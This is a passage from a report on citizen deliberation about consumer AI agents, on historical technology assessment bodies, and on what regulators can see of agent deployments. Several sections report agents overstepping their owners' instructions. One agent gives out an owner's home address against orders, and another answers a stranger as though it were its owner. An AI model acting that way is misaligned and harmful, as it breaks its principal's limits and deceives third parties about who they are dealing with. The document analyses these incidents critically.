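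Everyone would answer the same questions before and after. The questions should test what people know and whom they trust, and ask about specific rules with their drawbacks stated, such as making agents identify themselves even if fewer strangers then reply. If the people who got only the briefing moved towards heavy users' views, that would suggest knowledge was the cause. If only the people with agents moved, and they scored no better on the knowledge questions, familiarity or self-interest would be the likelier cause.

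## What happens when ordinary citizens study AI

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India studied AI agents and said how companies should build and use them. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event, called the Industry-Wide Forum, as a deliberative poll. The forum is probably the closest anyone has come to finding out what the public would think of agents if people knew more about them.

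Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if agents protected their privacy and waited for their final approval. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

These views are sensible, but people who have never studied agents hold similar ones. Half of the Australians in the Conjointly survey, for example, wanted an agent to check with them even on everyday tasks. Neither Meta's summary nor Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives percentages from before and after the forum or mentions a control group, so while we know roughly where participants ended up, we can't tell how much studying agents influenced their views.

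### How the forum worked

Participants began with briefing materials that outside reviewers had checked for balance and accuracy. The reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American non-profit) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers later answered participants' questions as experts.

Another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, advised the companies involved, helped to check the briefings, and held its own online dialogues about agents, which the lab planned to draw on. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round of those dialogues, with questions such as how people would trade convenience and speed against oversight. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the group argued that companies should not decide alone how agents develop.

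The forum's participants met by video in small groups. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the platform, which they helped to build, in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. It is designed for groups of about 8 to 15 and has no human moderator. Software keeps a queue of speakers and privately nudges people who have been quiet, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has barely discussed. Each speaker usually gets up to 45 seconds. At the end, the group writes questions for a panel of experts.

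Software seems to moderate these discussions about as well as a person. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three groups.

People who struggle with technology or have no quiet room at home are less likely to join online meetings. This is a drawback when the subject is agents, because these people are probably also less likely to have used one.

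### What people learned about smart glasses

In the same month, Meta and the lab held a separate forum on AI glasses with 319 Americans. Glasses raise some of the same problems as agents, since they can record people who never agreed to it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published detailed results from before and after the discussions:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
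|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process their surroundings and decide by themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The wearer controls when glasses process and record | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Governments decide how people can use glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |
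| No rules govern how people use glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Some of these changes came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Support for letting governments decide rose by 7.3 percentage points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7.4. The average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. But support for having no rules in public fell by 11.5 points, so some people must have changed sides.

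Participants learned more about AI terms than about how the technology works. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to "hallucinate" rose from 38% to 55%. There were smaller gains in the share who could say how AI models learn, from 40% to 47%, and in the share who knew what kind of data language models use, from 12% to 13%.

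A person can decide whether a stranger's glasses should film them without knowing how the software was trained, but they do need to know what the glasses can do. The lab concluded that firsthand experience would help people learn this.

The lab also surveyed a control group but published only a comparison of the two groups at the start. The figures therefore can't rule out that some people would have changed their answers anyway when asked a second time.

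### When users and non-users meet

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots is more useful for comparing people who use AI with people who don't. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov sought participants by interviewing 16,344 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in joining. The lab invited 3,974 of them and kept most of the others as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed.

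The forum probably attracted people who were unusually interested in AI. Before it began, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar tool. More than two years later, Pew Research Center found only 49% of American adults using chatbots. YouGov weighted the forum's results, but weighting can't fully correct for this difference in interest.

American users and non-users started far apart on some questions. Users were about 20 percentage points more in favour of making chatbots humanlike, and 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use them however they liked, including for romance. After the discussions, both groups had generally moved towards each other, though the gaps narrowed only slightly.

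If users' opinions came mainly from knowing more, we would expect non-users to account for most of the change in opinion. Both groups changed their views, which suggests that users also had something to learn. But this is weak evidence about heavy agent users, because the forum counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot as a user.

People's answers can also move closer together without any discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums with control groups that had only answered the surveys. The control groups' opinions consistently converged, so some of the narrowing between users and non-users might have happened without the forums. The analysis left out people's characteristics, so it doesn't show whether the gap between users and non-users narrowed in the control groups.

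They did find a change that repeating the survey could not explain. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they later rate it 4, 5 and 6, their ratings are closer together but their order is the same. If they instead rate it 6, 5 and 4, their ratings are just as close but their order has reversed. Kendall's tau, a statistic that measures how well the order is preserved, would be 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Tau was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, which means that the order changed more among people who took part in the forums than among people who only answered the surveys.

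An experiment with chatbots offers some reassurance that these changes don't depend entirely on Stanford's briefings. In *DeliberationBench*, Americans who discussed a policy with a chatbot for about ten minutes tended to change their minds in the same direction as people in earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. As far as we know, the chatbots weren't simply reciting the lab's booklet, although their training data may have included published results from the polls. Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

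Participants in the 2023 forum also rated, from 0 to 10, whether people should be able to use chatbots to help their relationships with others who don't know that AI is involved, which is close to the case of Robb's keyboard. Before the discussions, the average ranged from 2.7 in Spain to 4.4 in Brazil. The averages were between 5.8 and 6.6 when the proposal required the other person to know. People in all four countries seemed to understand the importance of disclosure before any expert had explained it.

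### Is there a heavy user in the room?

Most small groups that discuss agents will probably not include a heavy user. In March 2026 about one American adult in 22 had ever used an agent, so a group of ten randomly chosen adults had a 63% chance of including no one who had (21/22 to the tenth power). If agents like Muse have since raised the share of users to one in twelve, the chance is still 42%.

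Heavy users must be rarer, though nobody has measured how rare. The table assumes that they are one in a hundred adults.

| Share of the public | Chance that a group of 10 includes none | Chance that a panel of 60 includes none |
|---|---|---|
| One in 22 (had used an agent by March 2026) | 63% | 6% |
| One in 12 (a guess at the share since Muse) | 42% | 0.5% |
| One in 100 (an assumed share of heavy users) | 90% | 55% |

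A panel would need about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one heavy user. The actual chance is probably a little higher, because people who like AI seem more willing to accept the invitation.

Filling a random panel with heavy users would defeat its purpose. But if no member has used an agent, nobody in the group can correct someone who thinks that agents still stop at every login. The organisers could let members try agents themselves or invite heavy users as witnesses.

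Hands-on sessions would teach people what an agent does, but participants could easily miss how it fails. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of fifty. Someone who gives it five tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes and may end up trusting it too much. If ten members each try five tasks and compare notes, the chance that none of them sees a mistake falls to 36%. Members should also spend some time dealing with other people's agents, for instance by trying to buy a keyboard from a seller who may or may not be an agent.

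Heavy users could describe failures that a short session would miss, but they might also have too much influence. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 event at 38 American post-secondary institutions, where students discussed political, climate and economic reforms. When more people in a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group tended to move towards it, especially if the speakers gave good reasons or examples. Even members who hadn't spoken on the topic tended to move. The novelty of the arguments made no comparable difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a heavy user with plenty of good stories could sway a group without telling it much that was new.

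It would therefore be safer for heavy users to appear as witnesses before the whole panel than to join one of its small groups. The panel could question them and hear from people who had received messages from agents.

Open consultations have almost the opposite problem. When a government invites comments on a draft rule, people decide for themselves whether to reply, and those who already know and care about agents are more likely to do so. If heavy users are 1% of the public but ten times as likely to respond as anyone else, they will make up about 9% of the respondents. The keyboard buyer is unlikely to respond if he doesn't know that an agent wrote to him. Consultations are useful for finding failures that a panel might never hear of, but they don't reliably show what the public wants.

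### Who pays and who sets the questions

Six companies backed the forum on agents: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. They had commercial reasons to do so, since Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab told them in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the forum would show what users wanted from agents, improve the fit between their products and the market, and build trust.

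A sceptic could also point out that participants in these forums tend to become more positive about AI. The lab has published figures for ten national samples from its events with Meta between 2023 and 2025. In every one, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the event than before. The increase ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information left the average opinion almost unchanged.

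Participants don't simply adopt the sponsor's view. Meta sells AI glasses, yet participants in its forum became much more opposed to glasses that record without being prompted and to having no rules for using AI glasses in public. Outside experts had also checked the briefing materials. Only 20% of participants thought the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, though people may not always notice such attempts.

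Control of the agenda is harder to defend against because participants can only vote on the proposals in front of them. At the glasses forum, they rated five options for who should decide how people use the glasses in public: the wearers, companies, governments, the AI assistant, or no rules at all. None of these options gave the people being filmed a say. Participants still worried about those people, and one said that constant recording would "disrespect other people that may not want to be captured". The report includes their concern as a comment but gives no percentage for it.

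The forum on agents may have had a similar bias. Meta lists two guiding questions for it: how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions leave out people who aren't users, such as someone who receives an agent's email. Participants wanted to know when they are dealing with an agent, which applies to recipients too, but a forum designed around recipients might also have asked whether they should be able to refuse to deal with one.

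In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll whose agenda came from a Colorado law rather than a company. The law's proposals concerned AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Rental applicants rarely choose the software that scores them, so the law is less about what users value than about people affected by software they didn't choose.

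However, the Colorado group was too small to measure opinion precisely. If half of its 52 members supported a proposal, statewide support could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%, even if the members were a random sample.

### How long a verdict lasts

AI agents have changed a lot since the forum in November 2025, so some of the product information in its briefings is probably out of date.

People's priorities may last longer. The glasses forum tested this by asking participants to imagine that ten years had passed and AI glasses had become common. After the discussions, 82.6% wanted the wearer to control recording in that future, compared with 85.5% in the present. Opposition to glasses that always decide for themselves was also nearly the same, at 71% and 73%. People can't anticipate everything about a future product, but asking a panel about both present and future agents would at least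 show which of its conclusions depend on today's technology.

Even a lasting verdict is of little use if nobody acts on it. Meta's summary of the forum on agents names no product that the company changed as a result. About a year after participants said they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, Meta's own agent answered Robb's buyer as though it were Robb. One incident doesn't show that Meta ignored the forum. The company may have used the results in ways it hasn't described, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it did.

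Governments can also consult citizens too late. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people in early 2024 to write recommendations on AI, but negotiators had already agreed on the text of the European Union's AI Act. The panel had missed the best time to change the law, though it could still try to influence how governments applied it.

Companies and governments could commit in advance to respond publicly to a panel's conclusions by a set deadline and to give reasons for anything they reject. British Columbia went further by putting its assembly's proposal to a referendum. A promise to respond would cost much less than a referendum and would let reporters check what happened.

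### Sending an agent to the meeting

Panels take a lot of time and leave out nearly everyone, so some researchers propose letting AI agents take part on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about a policy question, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

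The researchers, who all have ties to Google DeepMind, asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. When asked to compare them, people gave an average rating of 7.6 out of 10 to joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent instead, and 6.1 to having a single AI system interview them and write the policy alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that, on a questionnaire about each process, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and taking part in person. On the direct comparison, they closed only a little over half. The people who took part in person talked to four AI agents rather than to other citizens. Participants were evenly split on how being represented by an agent would compare with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human version in the study.

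A larger worry is that some people's agents would have more influence than others'. The team ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. For example, if someone wants to divide a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 between four priorities and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the person's score is 80 out of 100.

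People scored higher when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Someone who works with agents every day would be more likely to know which instructions help and might pay for a better model. Without limits on such advantages, the awareness gap could become a gap in political influence.

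Agents can also be too agreeable. In another 1,000 simulated discussions, agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers changed the topic to budgets to produce disagreement.

Simulating the public without interviewing anyone works much worse. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. They ran the simulation with six AI models.

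Among members of the real panel who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end. In the simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and all six ended with a majority for stopping. The results were similar when the agents could not see one another's arguments, which means that much of what looked like deliberation had little to do with discussion.

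This doesn't rule out the approach that Anthis and colleagues tested, because their agents had interviewed the people they represented. Most participants thought their agents had described their opinions accurately. But being interviewed is different from taking part. One participant felt "steamrolled" because their agent gave way too easily, and a person who isn't in the discussion can't interrupt when another speaker raises something new.

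Agents could still help human panels prepare. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments that people might want to consider, though they haven't tested how well this works. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it. Relying on agents to represent citizens would be especially awkward when the rules are about agents, since the companies being regulated would also have built the citizens' representatives.

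### A trial with two briefings

Researchers can check the factual beliefs that panel members rely on, though nobody can prove the members' values right or wrong. Before deciding whether agents should have to identify themselves, members could estimate how many people who receive a message from an agent currently realise that an agent wrote it, and how many would realise if the message were labelled. They could also estimate how often agents reveal an address after being told to keep it private. Researchers with access to company records and permission to contact recipients could then check these estimates.

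A trial could test whether panels depend too much on the people who brief them. A team chosen by AI companies would write one briefing, and a team chosen by consumer groups would write another. The organisers would randomly give each small group one of these briefings. They would also randomly choose half of the groups to spend a day using agents and receiving messages from them. A control group would only answer the surveys.

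A trial with about 1,140 participants in groups of ten would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the two briefings, or between groups with and without the hands-on day. This estimate allows for some influence among members of the same group. The size is realistic, since Meta's 2023 forum had more participants.

If both briefings led people to similar priorities, and participants estimated the facts better than the control group did, we would have good reason to trust citizen panels' judgement about agents. If people's priorities depended on who wrote their briefing, then who writes the briefings would matter more than which citizens take part. If the hands-on groups trusted agents more but were no better at estimating how often agents fail, organisers should be wary of demonstrations. Surveying everyone again six months later, with an update on product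 changes, would show how soon a panel needs to meet again.

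## What the history of technology assessment says about timing

AI agents keep changing while people study them. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when it is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, control "has become costly and slow".

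Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but changing the car also means changing much of what has been built around it, such as fuel stations and suburbs.

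Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm, and they can undo that harm quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he found in technologies that fail this test: construction that takes years, large units, high upfront costs and dependence on special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

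An AI agent looks easier to correct than a nuclear power station, since Meta or OpenAI can change a default setting for every user overnight. But somebody has to discover the mistake first, which is harder with agents. The man who came for Robb's keyboard did not know that an agent had invited him, so he could not have reported an agent's mistake. The awareness gap therefore weakens the first step of Collingridge's remedy, discovering the mistake, however quickly a company can change its software.

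Agents may also become harder to change as people come to depend on them. A landlord whose agent has answered tenants for two years may no longer employ anyone who could answer them, so a rule that would have cost him little in 2026 could by then be expensive to follow.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. A car maker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. He would accept a more modest rule, that people developing a technology should keep some easily corrected options among the alternatives. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but never explained how to identify them in advance or give them any influence.

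### Eighteen months for a report

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early warning of what new technologies might do. Members had complained for years that they had to take the word of the executive branch's experts.

A study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's staff checked whether they could do the work and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. Then a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to go ahead.

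For each major study, OTA assembled a new advisory panel of experts and interested parties. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* explains that the panel met two or three times and that OTA did not try to make the panellists agree. The office had about 200 staff, and it hired temporary specialists and outside contractors for particular studies. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board had to authorise the report's release. The report compared options but did not recommend one, because legislators wanted to make the value judgments themselves.

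A full study took 18 months on average, according to *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019). An article in *Governing*, a magazine about state and local government, attributes a significant part of the delay to using a new panel for each study.

OTA seems to have changed some decisions, though the best-known savings figures come from people who wanted to revive it. Graves and Schuman credit its study of the Social Security Administration's computer plans with saving $368 million, and say its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation helped save at least $60 billion. Nobody can know what Congress would have done without the warnings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that the reports too often came well after Congress had decided.

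OTA gave informal advice as well as writing reports. Graves and Schuman think the advice was at least as important, because congressional staff could ask OTA's researchers a question without waiting for a book-length report. If they are right, 18 months is a poor measure of how quickly the office could help.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, said that other agencies did the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Some Republicans also considered it biased, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Graves and Schuman argue that the main reason was symbolic, and that the new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own staff to gain the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised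 OTA's work but still wanted it closed for this reason. Given these motives, Congress might well have closed OTA even if it had worked faster.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken over much of the work. It published a trial assessment of the use of biometrics at the border in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had produced 32 full assessments by early 2025 and was expected to grow from 49 staff in 2019 to 175 in 2025. GAO has also added faster services. Its two-page briefings, called Spotlights, take three months, and members of Congress can get a consultation in as little as 24 hours. GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative, so it does not have to wait for a committee to notice a subject.

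In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Four days at the Danish Parliament

Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, partly to encourage public debate, as Heierbacher explains in *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board developed the consensus conference, a forerunner of today's citizen panels on AI.

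According to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025), a consensus conference has a panel of 12 to 16 citizens. They study the subject over two weekends, then question experts and policymakers at a public conference and write a joint document. At a conference on infertility, 13 people met at the Danish Parliament from October 29 to November 1, 1993, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Those four days and the two weekends come to about eight days for each member. The organisers need much longer, because they have to recruit the panel, write the briefings and find witnesses.

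Questioning experts in public lets other people check their answers. At a conference on gene therapy in September 1995, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. A lawyer in the audience could have challenged that claim if it was wrong, but in a closed meeting only the panel would have heard it.

One of the clearest effects on a political decision came early, when Parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme after a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament might have decided the same without the conference's panel, but the panel reported while Parliament could still use its advice.

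There is less evidence on consensus conferences in general. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, and concluded that such participation should help elected representatives rather than replace them. Blok (2007) wrote that researchers still knew little about how well the conferences opened expert knowledge to democratic debate.

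The Danish Board of Technology held just over 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, roughly one a year. At that rate, it could have examined AI agents once, but it would have had to neglect other subjects to keep returning to them. The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, though a successor organisation still holds the conferences.

### 37,000 forms and ten small groups

Britain tried to involve far more people. In 2002 and 2003 the government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. The government promised to consider the public's views along with those of its expert advisers. The debate included between 400 and 700 meetings and produced about 37,000 feedback forms, according to teaching material from The Open University.

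Anyone could fill in a form, so people who already felt strongly about GM crops were probably more likely to do so. Yet the debate's stated aim was to inform the government about public opinion "particularly at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). Ten "narrow but deep" discussion groups, which the organisers recruited separately, were a better source for that purpose. The organisers excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met at the beginning and end of the consultation, so the organisers could see whether its members had changed their minds.

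People usually remember the debate for concluding that the public grew warier of GM crops the more it learned about them. The forms are poor evidence for this because people who know a lot about GM crops and oppose them may already have been worried when they started reading about them. The small groups are better evidence because they met twice, but ten groups of the usual size include only about 80 people. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, which randomly assigned who received information, the average opinion barely moved.

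The official evaluators worked independently of the organisers and watched the debate from behind the scenes. In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) call it an unprecedented experiment for Britain and judge it innovative, but with several important flaws. A debate like that is not strong enough evidence for a claim about how learning changes opinion.

The timing of "GM Nation?" was better than its sampling. Ministers could hear from the public before deciding whether to allow GM crops to be grown commercially. There was no comparable public decision for a debate to inform before OpenAI launched Dots.

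### Studies and launches

Consumer agents changed at least four times between August and December 2026. In August, OpenAI released a plugin that reads and sends texts through Apple's Messages app. Meta's Muse reached consumers in September, and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan 64 days later, on December 2.

The table shows roughly when advice would have arrived if a legislator had asked for it on the day Dots launched. The times for the consensus conference and the national debate are estimates that include preparation.

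| Method | Time needed | Advice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| GAO consultation | As little as a day | September 30, 2026 |
| GAO Spotlight | 3 months | End of December 2026 |
| Consensus conference | Perhaps 6 months | Spring 2027 |
| National debate like "GM Nation?" | About a year | Autumn 2027 |
| Full OTA study | 18 months on average | End of March 2028 |

Only the consultation would have arrived before Dots reached the cheaper plan. The Spotlight would have missed it by about four weeks.

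A late study can still be useful because parts of it go out of date more slowly than others. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents, published on September 10, 2025, described current agents as limited to specific purposes, such as software development and self-driving vehicles. This was already doubtful, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent two months earlier and its Operator agent had bought Fowler's eggs in February. But GAO also asked how anyone could monitor agents and detect unintended consequences, and that question is at least as important now as it was then.

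Descriptions of products need an update every few months. A study of who should bear the cost of an agent's mistakes can take a year, because the answer depends less on what the latest version can do. An office that puts both in one report has to delay the descriptions until the study is finished.

### Keeping a staff ready

A permanent office can save time by starting work before anyone requests a study. Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office and, Transformer reports, was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. A new commission might have spent much of that time hiring. The article in Governing suggests that a revived OTA consult standing committees of outside experts, including one on software and AI, instead of assembling a panel for each study. Permanent staff could also keep watching a technology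 after its launch, as Collingridge recommended.

AI has renewed American interest in technology assessment. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both argue for rebuilding the expertise Congress lost when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million for OTA (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). Members of both parties have since proposed a new bill to revive the office, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026).

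Others would build on GAO. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science and technology team into law and authorise $13.4 million a year for it. The bill would require the team to look out for important new technologies and let GAO hire its specialists outside the usual civil service rules. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would set up an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended such an office in October 2019, nearly seven years earlier.

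Zach Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year. That is much more than any of these proposals would provide, but Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025.

Keeping politicians' support may be harder than finding the money, and both OTA and the Danish Board lost it. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved proposals to cut GAO's funding by 49%, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*. The committee's vote doesn't set the final budget, but an office that might lose half its money will struggle to plan years ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new OTA needs members of Congress to bring it questions early and keep coming back. Otherwise it could produce excellent reports on agents that nobody in Congress plans to read.

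### Making mistakes easy to undo

Lawmakers could also apply Collingridge's advice directly by requiring companies to make agents' actions easier to reverse. For example, they could require a short delay before an agent's purchase becomes final, and a log that investigators can check after a complaint. They could also require companies to build agents whose functions can be switched off individually. If Meta discovered that Muse was giving out addresses against its owners' wishes, it could stop that function within hours and use the logs to find the people affected.

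Such rules do not depend on anyone predicting the next mistake, so they would still help if the official study of agents came out a year late or got something wrong.

They would also take up users' time, mostly to guard against mistakes that never happen. If a rule required approval for 40 actions a week and each approval took 15 seconds, a user would spend ten minutes a week on approvals, or almost nine hours a year. Across Muse's 10 million accounts, that would be about 87 million hours a year. A delay that runs in the background would take much less of users' time. Croy's objection applies here, because nobody can say whether the protection is worth the time without knowing how often agents make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. Detailed logs could also harm privacy, since they might preserve messages from strangers who never agreed to deal with an agent.

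Some actions cannot be undone. Robb could not make his address private again after Muse had given it out. And a right to reverse an action helps only if somebody notices that something went wrong, so these rules would work better alongside labels on agents' messages or regular checks by a regulator.

### Slowing the rollout

Governments could instead make companies release agents more slowly, to give assessors time to catch up. If a serious problem emerged, it would have reached fewer people, and fewer businesses would have reorganised around the agent. Croy accepts slow development when people can reliably predict a technology's dangers. Some dangers of agents are already familiar, such as that they sometimes give out private information and that strangers can mistake an agent for its owner. Companies may be reluctant to slow down voluntarily. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge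 thought that competition makes people concentrate on improving the technology they have and neglect the alternatives.

The amount of slowing needed depends on the kind of study. The 64 days between the launch of Dots and their arrival on the $20 plan would have to increase by about half to allow time for a GAO Spotlight, and more than eightfold to allow time for an average OTA study.

The main drawback is that people who would benefit from agents have to wait. The early tester might have gone longer without noticing his missing invoice. Someone who finds it difficult to type or fill in forms could lose much more.

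A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people use it widely and build it into their lives. A complete pause on AI agents would therefore keep them easy to control, but people would learn little about their effects. A gradual release would be more informative, provided that researchers studied each stage.

OpenAI released Dots gradually, but the order of access depended on what users paid. Slowing a rollout this way could widen the awareness gap, because heavy users gain experience while everyone else waits. A company could learn more by choosing some early users at random, including people on free plans, and by surveying the strangers those users' agents contact.

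Rules that make mistakes easier to undo seem the best place to start, because introducing them will be harder once people depend on agents. These rules would still need permanent staff to look for mistakes that recipients miss. Slowing the rollout makes most sense for functions that can cause irreversible harm, such as sharing a home address with a stranger.

### Keeping a record of dates

To find out whether technology assessment can keep up with decisions, researchers could record when someone requested each study, when they received a first useful answer and when they got the final report. They could then compare these dates with when the decision the study was meant to inform was made. GAO's 32 assessments would be enough to start. If 24 out of 30 studies arrived in time, the office's long-run success rate would probably be between about 63% and 90%, which would be a respectable record.

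Researchers should also check how long an assessment stays accurate. They could list every factual claim it makes about a product and count how many were true on the day of publication and six months later. GAO's statement that agents were limited to specific purposes was probably already false when it was published.

Influence is harder to measure, because politicians may cite a study only to support what they already wanted to do. An assessment office with more requests than it can handle at once could draw lots to decide which to answer first. Researchers could then see whether legislators who got quick answers changed their bills more often than those who had to wait, and whether the changes reflected the findings.

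If quick answers arrived on time but changed nothing, hiring more analysts would not help much. If even a well-funded permanent office kept missing the decisions that mattered, the case for reversible deployments and slower rollouts would be much stronger.

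## What regulators and legislators can see of agent deployments

Officials who oversee AI agents need to know which agents are running, what those agents may do without asking for approval, how many people they reach and how they fail. The companies that make agents hold most of this information. Officials can demand company records where the law allows it, read incident reports, pay for outside tests, or use the products themselves.

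| What officials need to know | Where they can look | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents are running | Company announcements, traces that agents leave on websites | Agents that businesses set up for themselves, agents that look like an ordinary Chrome user |
| What the agents may do | Manuals, an official's own account | The permissions each user has granted |
| How many people they reach | Company records | Almost everything, unless the company shares it |
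| How they fail | Incident reports, complaints, outside tests | Failures that nobody recognised or reported |

An official can learn what an agent may do by using it through their own account, but is unlikely to find rare failures that way. Suppose Muse gives out an address against its owner's instructions in one of every thousand conversations with buyers. An inspector would need about 3,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If each of Muse's 10 million accounts had one conversation with a buyer a week, the mistake would happen about 10,000 times a week. The inspector could run enough tests by having software play the buyer, but only Meta's records could show how often the mistake happens with real buyers.

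### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025. The researchers used public sources and emails with the developers to look for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including who had tested it and how a user could stop it. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety and social impact, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

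| What the researchers looked for | Agents with nothing public, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Any testing by outsiders | 23 |
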